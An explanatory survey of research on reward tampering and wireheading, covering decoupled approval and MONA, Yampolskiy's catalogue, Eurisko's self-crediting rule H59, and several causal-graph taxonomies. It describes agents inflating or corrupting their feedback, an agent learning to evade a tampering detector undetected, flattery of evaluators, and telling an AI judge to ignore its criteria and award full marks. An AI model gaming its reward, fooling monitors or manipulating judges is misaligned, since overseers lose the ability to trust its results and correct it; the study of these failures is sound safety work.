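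The agent learns from approval, which is a person's rating of an action. The rating already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead and can pick whichever action has the highest approval now. But if the agent gets feedback on an action after taking it, an action that corrupts the feedback also inflates its own rating.

A person could avoid this by rating each action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for every rating. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step:

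1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy, an action a to take and a query k to submit for approval.
3. It carries out a, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. It receives a rating of k, including any corruption that a has caused.
5. The training algorithm makes k more or less likely in future, depending on the rating.

In Uesato and colleagues' two-action example, the desired action deserves an approval of 1 and the tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The table shows the ratings under decoupled approval. The averages assume the agent currently takes each action half the time.

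| Action submitted for approval | Rating if the agent takes the desired action | Rating if it tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired action | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tampering adds 10 to both ratings, so the desired action still rates 1 higher. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average ratings are 1 + 10p and 10p, which also differ by 1.

The general proof works the same way. In a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the update is the rating multiplied by ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. If the corruption c doesn't depend on the query, the average update is

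E[approval of k × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The second term is a product only because the agent draws a and k independently. It equals zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. The remaining term is the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval.

Independence at each step isn't enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When the estimates favour tampering, the agent tampers more often and also submits tampering for approval more often. It therefore tends to submit tampering when ratings are inflated, though neither causes the other. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions the agent is less likely to submit.

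Each version of Q-learning ran 100 times on the two-action example. With the correction, the agent favoured the desired action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval did so in 95 runs.

### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues then tested the method in REALab, Kumar and colleagues' simulated world, where the positions of movable blocks store the agent's feedback. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 was behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small apples first.

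The approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed by more than 10 from what the network or reward function had written.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
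| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, so that rate is the standard to aim for. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered no more often.

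Much of the improvement came before decoupling, because a short-sighted approval agent has no reason to seek out blocks that aren't on its way. Short-sightedness may be enough to prevent tampering where the means of tampering are far from the task. It is less likely to be enough when a single action can do a lot, such as an instruction that sets off many smaller steps, because that one action could complete the tampering.

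The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and it lowered the agent's reward and ended the episode when it was more than 50 per cent sure. It caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. A detector could make the problem worse by hiding it, since the designers would see detected tampering disappear during training and might conclude that the agent had stopped. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with a method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

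Each result is an average of only two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the agents with ordinary rewards, whose rates differed by about 20. The gap between 78 and 84 per cent therefore means little, and so does the small difference in score between the two policy-gradient approval agents.

The experiments also used far more feedback than people could give. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, with ratings from a network that could already do the task. A person would have to judge actions the agent never took, without seeing what they would have led to. If the person judges them badly, the agent learns the wrong preferences even with decoupling.

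The proof also depends on tampering affecting all ratings equally. A drug that makes a supervisor more generous about everything roughly fits this assumption, but propaganda in favour of one action doesn't. In the two-action example, suppose the agent tampers with probability p, and tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering itself. The desired action's rating then averages 1 and tampering's averages 10p, so tampering gets the higher average rating only if the agent tampers more than one time in ten. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can work even for this kind of corruption if the agent rarely tampers at first, but they haven't proved it.

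### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

*MONA*, the 2025 paper on reward hacking, builds on the combination of short-sighted training and far-sighted approval. In *MONA*, the training algorithm reinforces each action only for

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

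Suppose a coding agent can edit a settings file in its first step so that the grader passes anything in its tenth. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the reward in the tenth. Under *MONA*'s objective, the edit receives only its own immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no use in the edit won't approve it, so training doesn't reinforce it, even if nobody recognises it as tampering. Training also doesn't reinforce a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand, so the agent may miss strategies better than any the overseer could recognise.

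*MONA* aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Hacking within a single step needs other remedies. The approval agents in REALab that learned without decoupling had the same weakness.

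## Yampolskiy's catalogue of wireheading

Researchers discussed reward tampering under the name wireheading before most of the experiments on it were done. Yampolskiy surveyed that discussion in his 2014 paper on utility function security. He uses the word for any case in which an agent triggers its reward system directly instead of doing what normally earns the reward. His examples include rats, counterfeiters and superintelligent machines, and he groups them by what happens rather than by which part of the reward process it affects.

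### Rats and exams

Yampolskiy traces the term "wireheading" to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. They implanted wire electrodes in a part of rats' brains that deals with reward, and each press of a lever sent a small shock to that area. By Yampolskiy's account, the rats pressed the lever without rest and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. They lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

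The electrode affects the reward signal. Like an agent that overwrites its reward in memory, the rat has to repeat the action for every new burst of reward.

Yampolskiy then widens the definition to include drugs, counterfeit money, paid product reviews and contraception, because in each case people get a reward without the behaviour it normally accompanies. His example of cheating at school includes several kinds of tampering. A student can bribe the teacher, which corrupts the feedback, or copy someone else's work, which gives the teacher false information about who did it. A student can also hack into the school's computer and change the grade, which alters the signal and is the only one of the three methods that a more secure computer would prevent.

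### Eurisko

Yampolskiy wrote in 2014 that examples of wireheading in machines were very rare. He gave two, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University began planning in 1976. Eurisko looked for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields such as number theory and circuit design, mainly by modifying the ones it already had. It assigned each concept and heuristic a "Worth" of up to 1,000, which rose or fell with results. Other things being equal, it gave priority to heuristics with a higher Worth. Eurisko was not a reinforcement learner, but Worth worked much like a reward.

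In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes a new rule, H59, that quickly reached a Worth of 999. At first he couldn't see what the rule was doing so well. It turned out that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Johnson gives a similar account, in which the rule wrote its name in the "My Creator" field of the concepts with the highest Worth.

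H59 didn't change how Eurisko calculated Worth. It falsified a record that the calculation relied on, so this was input tampering.

Lenat found such rules hard to stop, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Yampolskiy describes this as separating the code of the reward function from the code that Eurisko could change. But protecting the reward calculation wouldn't by itself have stopped H59, which didn't change it. The protected code would also have had to control which rules could write to the list of discoverers, and Lenat doesn't say whether it did.

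In Yampolskiy's other case, Lenat left Eurisko running overnight and often found it "dead" in the morning. The program had changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. It could then meet the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. This was reward-function tampering. The evidence is weaker than for H59, because Yampolskiy quotes the story as Lenat's and cites the 1983 article, but the article doesn't contain it.

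Eurisko also exploited rules that it couldn't change, although Yampolskiy doesn't mention this. Lenat used the program to design fleets for a tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people, which was still enough. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

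None of these cases required a program that planned to cheat. Eurisko produced many variations and kept those that scored well, so a rule that raised its own score by accident could survive.

### Scenarios for more capable machines

Yampolskiy lists eight ways in which a more capable machine might wirehead. He discusses sensory illusions separately, as "indirect wireheading". Only some of these nine are ways of corrupting the reward process.

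| Scenario | What the machine does | What the scenario describes | Link it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stimulation | Imitates a press of its reward button in its own circuits | Route | Reward signal |
| Overconsuming resources | Turns all matter into memory to store an ever larger reward | Consequence | None |
| Killing humans | Removes people who might reduce its reward | Motive and consequence | None |
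| Ontological crisis | Changes how it represents the world, so that its reward function no longer fits | Accident, or a route if deliberate | Beliefs that the reward function takes as input |
| Switching to an easier goal | Rewards itself for something simple, or for something that would happen anyway | Route | Reward function |
| Endless reward loop | Repeats one simple rewarded action forever | Gaming | None |
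| Changing human desires | Makes people content with the world as it is | Route or gaming | What people judge, if their judgement sets the reward |
| Reward inflation | Raises the number of points for each action | Route | Reward function |
| Sensory illusions | Creates a virtual world in which it has done the task | Route | Observation |

The machine in the first scenario resembles the rat, but Yampolskiy warned against assuming that it feels pleasure. He knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain. Taking points away from such a machine might not cause it pain, but the machine could still react dangerously to defend them.

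Overconsumption depends on a reward with no upper limit. If the machine stores its reward as an ordinary binary number, n bits can hold values up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum. Capping the reward would remove this reason to acquire memory, but the machine could still set its reward to the cap and acquire resources to protect that setting.

Yampolskiy's machine would kill humans to remove anything that might leave it with less than the maximum reward. A machine that earned its reward without tampering could have the same motive if people were able to switch it off, so this motive doesn't depend on tampering either.

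An ontology is the set of things an agent takes the world to contain. An agent that earns reward for diamonds might learn to represent the world as atoms, and then nothing in its representation might count as a diamond under its reward function. This can happen without the agent trying to cheat. Yampolskiy adds that a clever agent might change its ontology on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism.

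Reward inflation raises an agent's total reward and can also change its preferences. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point for washing a plate and 3 for washing a pan. If it multiplies both rewards by 100, a pan is still worth three plates, so its preference between them stays the same. That preference changes only if it raises the rewards unevenly. A standard agent gains from raising the rewards either way, and Yampolskiy expects such a machine to end up spending all its time doing so.

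Yampolskiy illustrates the endless loop with people and scripts that repeat simple actions to collect points in online games. The boat that circled in CoastRunners has the same fault, and the reward process remains intact in both cases. Some of Eurisko's rules also looped endlessly by triggering themselves, but Johnson presents these loops as ordinary bugs and doesn't suggest that they raised the rules' Worth.

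The scenario about human desires is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how the machine gets its reward. In one version, the machine makes people perfectly happy with the universe as it is, and so earns points for their happiness without doing any difficult work. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy discusses "perverse instantiation", in which a machine carries out an order literally but disastrously. A machine that has to make everyone happy might give them all a daily mixture of cocaine, Ecstasy and other drugs. He presents this as a danger even from machines that don't wirehead.

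A machine that drugs people could be corrupting its feedback or exploiting a badly defined reward function. If people's ratings train the reward model, the drugs corrupt those ratings, and designers need ratings from people the machine can't reach. If the reward function measures happiness, the drugs satisfy it as written, and designers need a better definition of what they want.

### What the delusion box changes

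Yampolskiy also writes, in summarising some theoretical results, that a reinforcement-learning agent will use the delusion box to modify its code, because its reward is part of what it observes. His reason is right, but he misstates what the agent does with the box. In Ring and Orseau's paper, the agent uses it to replace the reward in its observation with 1, and its code can't change in that part of the analysis.

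When its code can change, the reinforcement-learning agent in their simplified case behaves like an agent that only tries to survive. Yampolskiy writes a line earlier that a survival agent will definitely not choose to modify itself.

Yampolskiy describes the box correctly later in the paper, but the error matters because it makes input tampering look like a problem that designers could solve by protecting the agent's code. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine, despite its proofs, would use the box.

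### The proposed remedies

Yampolskiy objects to every remedy he reviews. The table lists eight of them, the route each could address, and his main objections.

| Remedy | His objection | Route it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function | It may limit the system's abilities, and a superintelligence could break in or influence its designers | Reward-function tampering |
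| Reset the function after a set time | The agent can make one temporary edit after another | Reward-function tampering |
| Build in a revulsion against changing the function | Much the same as for a hidden function | Reward-function tampering |
| Make the agent indifferent to changes in the function | Indirect actions or other agents could get around it | Reward-function tampering |
| Impose external controls | Rules and regulations are unlikely to work well on machines | Any route whose use others can detect |
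| Rely on competition between agents | A superintelligence may have no competitors | None directly |
| Have the agent learn its utility function | It may learn to value the wrong thing | Tampering with the signal or feedback, if the agent treats them as evidence |
| Bind the utility function to the real world | It isn't obvious how to do this | Input tampering |

Yampolskiy expects hiding the function to work for early systems and those below human level. He objects to relying on it for superintelligent systems, which might also gain access to the function through a third party.

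An agent can edit its reward function again after each reset. If the function resets every ten steps and the edit takes one step, the agent can still collect the maximum reward on nine steps out of ten. Resetting does help against an edit that the agent made by accident and has no reason to repeat.

Yampolskiy's objection to indifference is less convincing. An agent with a hidden reward function still gains by changing it, so it has a reason to look for a way to access it. An agent that is indifferent to such changes gains nothing from them, whether it makes them itself or gets someone else to make them. But it can still gain by falsifying its observations.

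Yampolskiy doubts that external rules would control machines, but he thinks a network of connected machines might police its members. One machine could notice that another is wireheading and correct it, provided the machines don't share rewards or collude.

The argument from competition is that machines that wirehead will stagnate while others improve. Tomasik (2014) similarly argues that evolution favours agents that don't fake their input signals, though he calls his wider argument about wireheading speculative. But H59 did well in competition with other rules inside Eurisko because it had learned to inflate the score that decided the competition. Competition eliminates cheats only if survival depends on something they can't falsify, as an animal's survival depends on eating and not just on feeling full.

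Yampolskiy cites Daniel Dewey's proposal for learned utility, which is to give an agent many possible utility functions and let it update the probability of each from what it observes. He cites Bill Hibbard's belief-based reward as a way to bind utility to the real world.

Yampolskiy also reports a growing consensus that sufficiently rational agents will choose not to wirehead. Dewey extended this argument to sensors. If an agent interferes with a sensor, its history will contain evidence of the interference, and a well-designed utility function will give less weight to the sensor's readings. The argument therefore depends mostly on the design of the function. Yampolskiy's main reply is that even an agent that is 99 per cent accurate will make mistakes about changes to itself.

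He considers another objection to the consensus, that some intelligent people take drugs. He answers that people have no explicit reward function and often have no goal they would refuse to give up. In support, he cites research that found that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs. The finding is weak support because many other differences between people could explain it, and it doesn't show how a machine with an explicit reward function would behave.

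### Outside attackers and later work

Yampolskiy's catalogue is broad enough to include attacks by outsiders. An enemy might hack a military robot to turn it against its designers, or capture and rewire it. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering by the agent's own influence on the reward process, so their definition excludes such attacks, even though an outsider can change the same code and do the same damage as the agent. Yampolskiy suggests monitoring a machine's behaviour for signs that its reward function has changed, which could work whether the agent or an outsider made the change.

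Unlike a list of routes, the scenarios about resources and killing humans also cover what the machine does next to increase or protect its reward. In the system administrator example, those later actions caused most of the damage.

Because "wireheading" covers so many routes, a claim about it can be true of one route and false of another. For example, a rational agent may have no reason to rewrite its utility function but a strong reason to use a delusion box. Everitt and Hutter use the word more narrowly in their 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning, for an agent that takes a shortcut to maximum reward through its reward sensor.

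Yampolskiy also published his paper as a book chapter with a nearly identical abstract. He again concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) add a motive that the 2014 scenarios lack. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, they argue that a machine might change its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail. Like the agent whose trading partner can read its reward function, such a machine would change its goals because of how others would respond, not because the new goals were easier to achieve. Current-function optimisation might therefore not stop it.

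## How causal-graph taxonomies divide the routes

Yampolskiy's catalogue groups cases of wireheading by what happens in them. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter instead group failures by which part of the reward process goes wrong, an approach that grew out of an idea of the philosopher Toby Ord. Their method starts with a causal graph. The analyst draws a node for everything that the agent might influence on the way from its actions to its reward. Some nodes are functions, such as the program that calculates the reward, and others are signals or states, such as a camera image. The analyst then asks two questions about each node:

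- Can it be wrong even if the agent leaves it alone? A function may contain a mistake or respond wrongly to an unusual input, and a signal may mislead.
- Can the agent, or anything else, improperly change it?

The method assumes that the agent and its designers agree on what counts as an action, an observation and a time step. Everitt and Hutter warn that disagreement can cause subtle errors. The method also can't reveal a route through a node that the analyst forgot to draw.

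### Three kinds of reward

Everitt and Hutter apply the method to a reward function that never changes after launch, a person who gives rewards directly (for example, with a thumbs-up button), and a reward model that keeps learning from people. The table shows the results of asking the two questions. The RoadRunner and robot hand cases are real, and the others are hypothetical.

| Source of reward | Node | Wrong without any change to it | Changed by the agent |
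|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | Reward function | An agent in the video game RoadRunner dies at the end of level one, which spares it the harder level two | The agent installs its own update |
| Fixed function | Observation | A bug in a GPS receiver shows a car at its destination | A surveillance system blacks out its cameras |
| Fixed function | Reward signal | The function that produced it is wrong | A system administrator program raises a variable in memory |
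| Person | The person | An owner gives full reward under threat | A supervisor takes a drug that makes people approve of anything |
| Person | What the person sees | A robot hand in front of a ball seems to be holding it | An agent adds flattering stories to a news feed |
| Person | Reward signal | The person's judgement is wrong | A robot bangs its head on a wall to press the reward button there |
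| Reward model | Reward model | It has too few parameters to represent what people want | The agent swaps it for one that always returns the maximum |
| Reward model | Observation | A supervisor has a smile painted on their face, at the agent's suggestion | As for a fixed function |
| Reward model | Feedback data | A leading question gets a predictable answer | AIgov submits residents' preferences itself |

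The graph for a reward model also has nodes for the person and what they see. Everitt and Hutter group corruption of the person, their view and their feedback in this graph as "data corruption", because the only harm from all three is bad data and the same remedies apply. Everitt and Hutter don't regard any fault in the table as much milder than the others. Each can remove almost all of the agent's reason to do its task.

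The same act can belong to different categories in different systems. If the button on the robot's head gives reward directly, banging it corrupts the reward signal, and the robot has to bang it again for more reward. In a later version of the example, the button trains a reward model, so each bang corrupts the feedback data and can affect rewards long afterwards.

Locating a change is easier than locating a mistake, because a mistake is often a mismatch between a function and its input, and which of the two looks wrong depends on the designers' assumptions. Everitt and Hutter list the painted smile under misleading observations, but a more advanced reward model would detect that the smile was fake, so the fault could equally lie in the model. They say much the same about the leading question.

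### From three classes to two

In the 2019 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues first distinguish gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, from tampering, in which it modifies that process. The two questions from 2018 therefore become the main division. They then divide tampering into three classes, according to whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains the reward function, or the reward function's input.

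Tampering with the reward signal is no longer a separate category, so the program that raises a variable in memory is now an example of reward-function tampering. The distinction matters little for a current-function agent, which has no reason to change either the signal or the function.

The 2019 version illustrates feedback tampering by adding an expert and a fool to the rocks-and-diamonds board. The expert truthfully tells the agent what the user wants, while the fool reports that rocks and diamonds are both worth +1. The reward model uses the values reported by whichever one the agent visits. Suppose the user wants only diamonds, and the agent can push one diamond and two rocks into the goal area. After visiting the expert, the agent pushes in only the diamond and receives 1 per step. After visiting the fool, it pushes in all three objects and receives 3 per step, although the intended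 reward is −1.

Feedback tampering has its own class partly because it changes which agent designs are attractive. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function, which can help if the function is fixed and correct, but a reward model is supposed to change. In a variant of the board, the expert and the fool chase the agent, and a TI-considering agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

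The 2021 revision has only two classes, reward-function tampering and input tampering, and Everitt and colleagues now put corrupted feedback in the first. They also changed their example of reward-function tampering. The 2019 board had no user, and the reward function was correct at the start. The 2021 board adds a user who can correct the function, so tampering and correction act on the same settings, Θ.

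The merger makes sense mathematically, since a forged rating and an edited program both affect the reward through Θ. It is less useful for protecting a real system, because a developer can lock a program but not the opinions of the people who rate the agent's work. The three classes from 2019 preserve this distinction.

Some examples also changed category. In 2018, the GPS bug was classified as a mistake in the observation function and the robot hand as misleading observation. By 2019, both were classified as input tampering. By the paper's opening question, both look more like gaming, because the car may only be using a bug that was already there and the robot hand didn't alter the video.

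### Whether input tampering is gaming

The definitions also conflict, because both versions exclude gaming from tampering but describe input tampering as a kind of gaming. Everitt and colleagues explained in 2019 that input tampering is gaming because the agent exploits the reward function's inability to determine the true state of the world.

Each description is reasonable, but they assume that the reward process starts at different points. If the process includes the camera, a robot that tapes a picture over the lens has changed the process. If it starts when the image reaches the reward function, the robot has not changed the process but has found an image that the function scores wrongly.

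Other authors have had the same difficulty. DeepMind defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. But one of its examples, a student copying another student's homework, is input tampering, like Yampolskiy's example of cheating at school. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking, in which the reward function measures what it was designed to measure but this is a poor guide to the real objective, from wireheading, in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. The paper then calls wireheading a subset of reward hacking, which doesn't fit that distinction.

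The conflict disappears if the reward process starts at the world and includes the sensors, because input tampering then counts as tampering, not gaming. The comparison with gaming is still useful because a better reward function can help against both, though the improvement that stops one may not stop the other. Everitt and colleagues note that belief-based reward addresses false observations but not other kinds of gaming. In one of their examples, an elevator loses reward for every second that people spend waiting for it. It picks people up quickly but never drops them off, and it would do the same even if it knew exactly where they were.

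### Six arrows

Majha and colleagues start from AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, whose actions affect only the world outside it. They then add arrows from the agent's action to parts of its own reward process. Each arrow is a possible way to wirehead:

1. The agent changes its reward signal.
2. It changes its reward function so that every state earns the maximum.
3. It replaces its observations with the most rewarding one.
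4. It changes the observation function so that every state produces that observation.
5. It edits its belief about the world.
6. It changes the routine that updates its beliefs.

An arrow represents an opportunity, but the agent may have no motive to use it. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by changing its observations. It has a motive to use arrows 3 and 4 when the reward depends on what it observes, and arrows 5 and 6 when the reward depends on what it believes.

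Majha and colleagues tested the first four arrows in the gridworld software AIXIjs, on boards from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 tiles. The agent had to find a dispenser that gave out reward with a fixed probability, and it lost reward for moving or bumping into walls. Stepping on a blue tile triggered one kind of tampering. When the tile tampered with the reward signal, it set every later reward to about 10¹⁶. To tamper with observations, it made the agent see gold all around it wherever it went. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while less powerful ones sometimes failed to.

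The paper doesn't report how often each agent tampered. The result was almost certain in advance, because the agent only had to step on a tile to get far more reward than it could without tampering. It would have been more informative to test the prediction that an agent whose reward doesn't depend on its observations won't tamper with them. The experiments also do little to distinguish arrow 1 from arrow 2, because a single visit to the tile changed every later reward in both cases.

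Majha and colleagues also define vulnerability to wireheading by comparing behaviour. For an environment q, let Π_D(q) be the set of policies the agent would follow if it could affect only the world outside it, and let Π_P(q) be the set it would follow if it could also affect parts of its reward process. The agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)

in every environment q, leaving aside those in which either set contains all possible policies. It is strongly vulnerable if the two sets never have a policy in common.

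The condition "in every environment" is too strict. If walls completely surround the blue tile, both versions of the agent will search for the dispenser in the same way. One such board is enough to make the agent count as not vulnerable, even if it steps on the tile on every other board. Requiring a difference in only some environments would solve this, but the definition would still include harmless changes. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might improve its observation function. A robot that repairs its own camera would be an example.

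In these graphs, a person designs the original functions but takes no part once the agent is running, so no arrow represents corrupted feedback.

Majha and colleagues conjecture that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming, which they define as exploiting flaws in the design of the reward function. Everitt and Hutter's examples from 2018 seem to contradict this. In their GPS example, the flaw is in the receiver, not the reward function, and the car can benefit without corrupting any part of itself. Another hypothetical agent accidentally damages its reward function while improving itself. This is neither wireheading nor specification gaming, because the agent isn't trying to get more reward.

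### Other ways to divide them

*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an online post, uses "wireheading" only for changing the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm. Its other categories are gaming, input tampering and reward-function tampering. The post separates the four by the conditions that make them possible. Gaming can happen in any setting, and input tampering whenever the reward function can't observe the full state of the world. Only an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on, can change the reward function or signal. For instance, an agent in a sealed simulation might hide something from its reward function but couldn't rewrite the function.

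One reader of the post suggested treating all three kinds of tampering as one, because a single design would prevent them. A cleaning robot that judged plans by its current values and its model of the world would predict that the trash would still be on the floor after it broke its camera. Another reader replied that this depends on what the robot's current values are. For example, a value function built from the language model GPT-3 might give a high score to typing a command that promises to feel amazingly good.

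The suggested design combines two remedies, current-function optimisation and belief-based reward. Without belief-based reward, the robot could still gain by breaking the camera. So even someone who accepts the design has a practical reason to treat input tampering as a separate category.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong objects that definitions based on causal diagrams cover only the measurements that the diagram specifies. He proposes that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards its intended goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it.

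Armstrong's example is an AI that has to raise the air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a disastrous way to raise the pressure, but it isn't wireheading, because it changes the whole atmosphere and not just the measurement. Armstrong accepts that some cases are unclear. If the domes grow and merge until one covers the planet, the AI has stopped wireheading at some point. A reader replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

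Armstrong's definition includes threats against people, which Everitt and Hutter had classified as a problem with using a person as the reward function. But the definition relies on a judgement about what counts as narrow. He thinks the boat that went in circles in CoastRunners was probably not wireheading, since hitting targets is much of what the game is about. A similar loop in SimCity would be closer to wireheading, because the score is supposed to reflect many aspects of running a city.

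*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) divides wireheading into two kinds. In motivation hacking, the agent changes the system that assigns value to outcomes. In representation hacking, it changes how it represents the world so that its goals seem to have been achieved. Each has an unplanned counterpart, called drift. A person's motivation drifts when they learn to like mushrooms, and their representation drifts when they decide that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection.

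Herd and colleagues include drift because preventing one kind of change can make another more likely. Fixed goals prevent motivation drift, but the agent may apply them to the wrong things as its concepts change. If new goals can form by association with old ones, as they do in people, the agent's values are less fragile. For example, a Christian who loses their faith may still want to help the poor. But if such an agent values rabbits, it may also come to value simulated rabbits, which are much easier to produce.

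Representation hacking is too broad a category to help in choosing a remedy. Herd and colleagues define it as changing the agent's model of the world, but their main example is a virtual environment that supplies false sense data. An agent that knows the environment is fake has changed its observations but not its beliefs. Majha and colleagues separate the two, using arrows 3 and 4 for observations and arrows 5 and 6 for beliefs.

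### How the categories match

The table matches each scheme's categories by what goes wrong. Armstrong's definition has no column because it is a single category that can include cases from several rows.

| What goes wrong | Everitt and Hutter, 2018 | Everitt and colleagues, 2019 and 2021 | Majha and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Herd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
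| The reward function has a flaw | Misspecified reward function | Gaming | Specification gaming | Gaming | None |
| The agent changes the signal | Reward corruption | Reward-function tampering | Arrow 1 | Wireheading | Motivation hacking |
| The agent changes the function | Reward-function corruption | Reward-function tampering | Arrow 2 | Reward-function tampering | Motivation hacking |
| The agent falsifies observations | Observation corruption | Input tampering | Arrows 3 and 4 | Input tampering | Representation hacking |
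| The agent changes its own beliefs | None | Belief tampering, discussed with input tampering | Arrows 5 and 6 | None | Representation hacking |
| The agent corrupts people's feedback | Data corruption | Feedback tampering in 2019, reward-function tampering in 2021 | None | None | None |

Three of the five schemes have no category for corrupted feedback, so they would need one before anyone could use them to analyse a chatbot trained on ratings. None of the columns covers steps after the reward, such as choosing which version of a self-improving agent to keep. The classification of harness tampering does include these steps.

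### Three hard cases

Whether a robot tampers with its input by putting a picture in front of its camera depends on where the state of the world ends and the observation begins. The 2019 paper uses the picture as an example of input tampering. Everitt and Hutter mention a strict division in which the state is the position of every atom and the observation is the part that the agent sees. The picture then belongs to the state, and the camera shows it accurately, so the observation is misleading but not corrupted. They mostly use a looser division, in which the observation includes any part of the world that directly affects what the sensors pick up. By that division, the robot has corrupted its observation.

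Majha and colleagues hold that an agent that acts only on the state of the world doesn't wirehead, so under the strict division their scheme wouldn't count the picture in front of the camera as wireheading. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* can more easily classify it as input tampering, which requires only that the reward function have incomplete information about the world. Armstrong's definition covers a small picture. It is less clear whether the definition covers a robot that builds a false room around the camera, because that manipulation is no longer small, even though the real floor is as dirty as before.

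The flattered evaluator is harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot calls an evaluator's essay brilliant, and the evaluator rates the chatbot highly. The rating is sincere and accurately recorded. The flattery may have exploited a weakness the evaluator always had, or it may have changed their judgement. Everitt and colleagues describe a social network that gradually erodes a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes whatever it shows. That network changes the user, but it is hard to say that a single compliment does.

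The classification of flattery also depends on the stage of training. While developers are still collecting feedback, flattery can distort the data that shape the reward model, which makes it a possible case of feedback tampering. Later, they may stop updating the reward model and use it to train another chatbot. If the reward model has learned to favour flattery, this chatbot will be gaming it by learning to flatter, without influencing any evaluator. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a usage of "reward hacking" that covers this later stage. Reward hacking in this sense can't be identified from the chatbot alone, because it depends on the reward function that trained the chatbot and on the true reward. Two chatbots could give the same flattering answer when one learned it by corrupting feedback and the other by gaming a fixed reward model.

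Under Armstrong's definition, the answer depends instead on the developers' goal. If they want good advice, a chatbot that wins ratings by flattery has taken over a narrow measure of that goal. If they only want users to feel pleased, the flattery achieves the goal.

The agent in the Gaia2 phone simulation confused a judging model with code-like text but didn't change the judge, so this would count as gaming under most of the schemes. It doesn't fit the definition of input tampering in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, which requires the reward function to receive the input it would have received if things had gone well, because the agent's text didn't resemble a good answer.

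A different message could change the classification. If the agent falsely claimed to have sent an email, and the judge had no other evidence, the judge would be receiving false information about the world, which would be input tampering. If the agent instead told the judge to ignore its marking criteria and award full marks, and the judge did so, the case would be on the border between gaming and reward-function tampering. The judge's parameters would be unchanged, which suggests gaming. But the criteria also help determine the reward, so they are part of the reward function's settings, and the message would have overridden them for that answer. A causal graph has separate nodes for the reward function and its input, whereas a language-model judge may read its criteria and the agent's work as one continuous text.

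## Which fixes close which routes

No fix closes every route. Isolation puts part of the reward process out of the agent's reach. Most other fixes leave it within reach but change what the agent gains by corrupting it.

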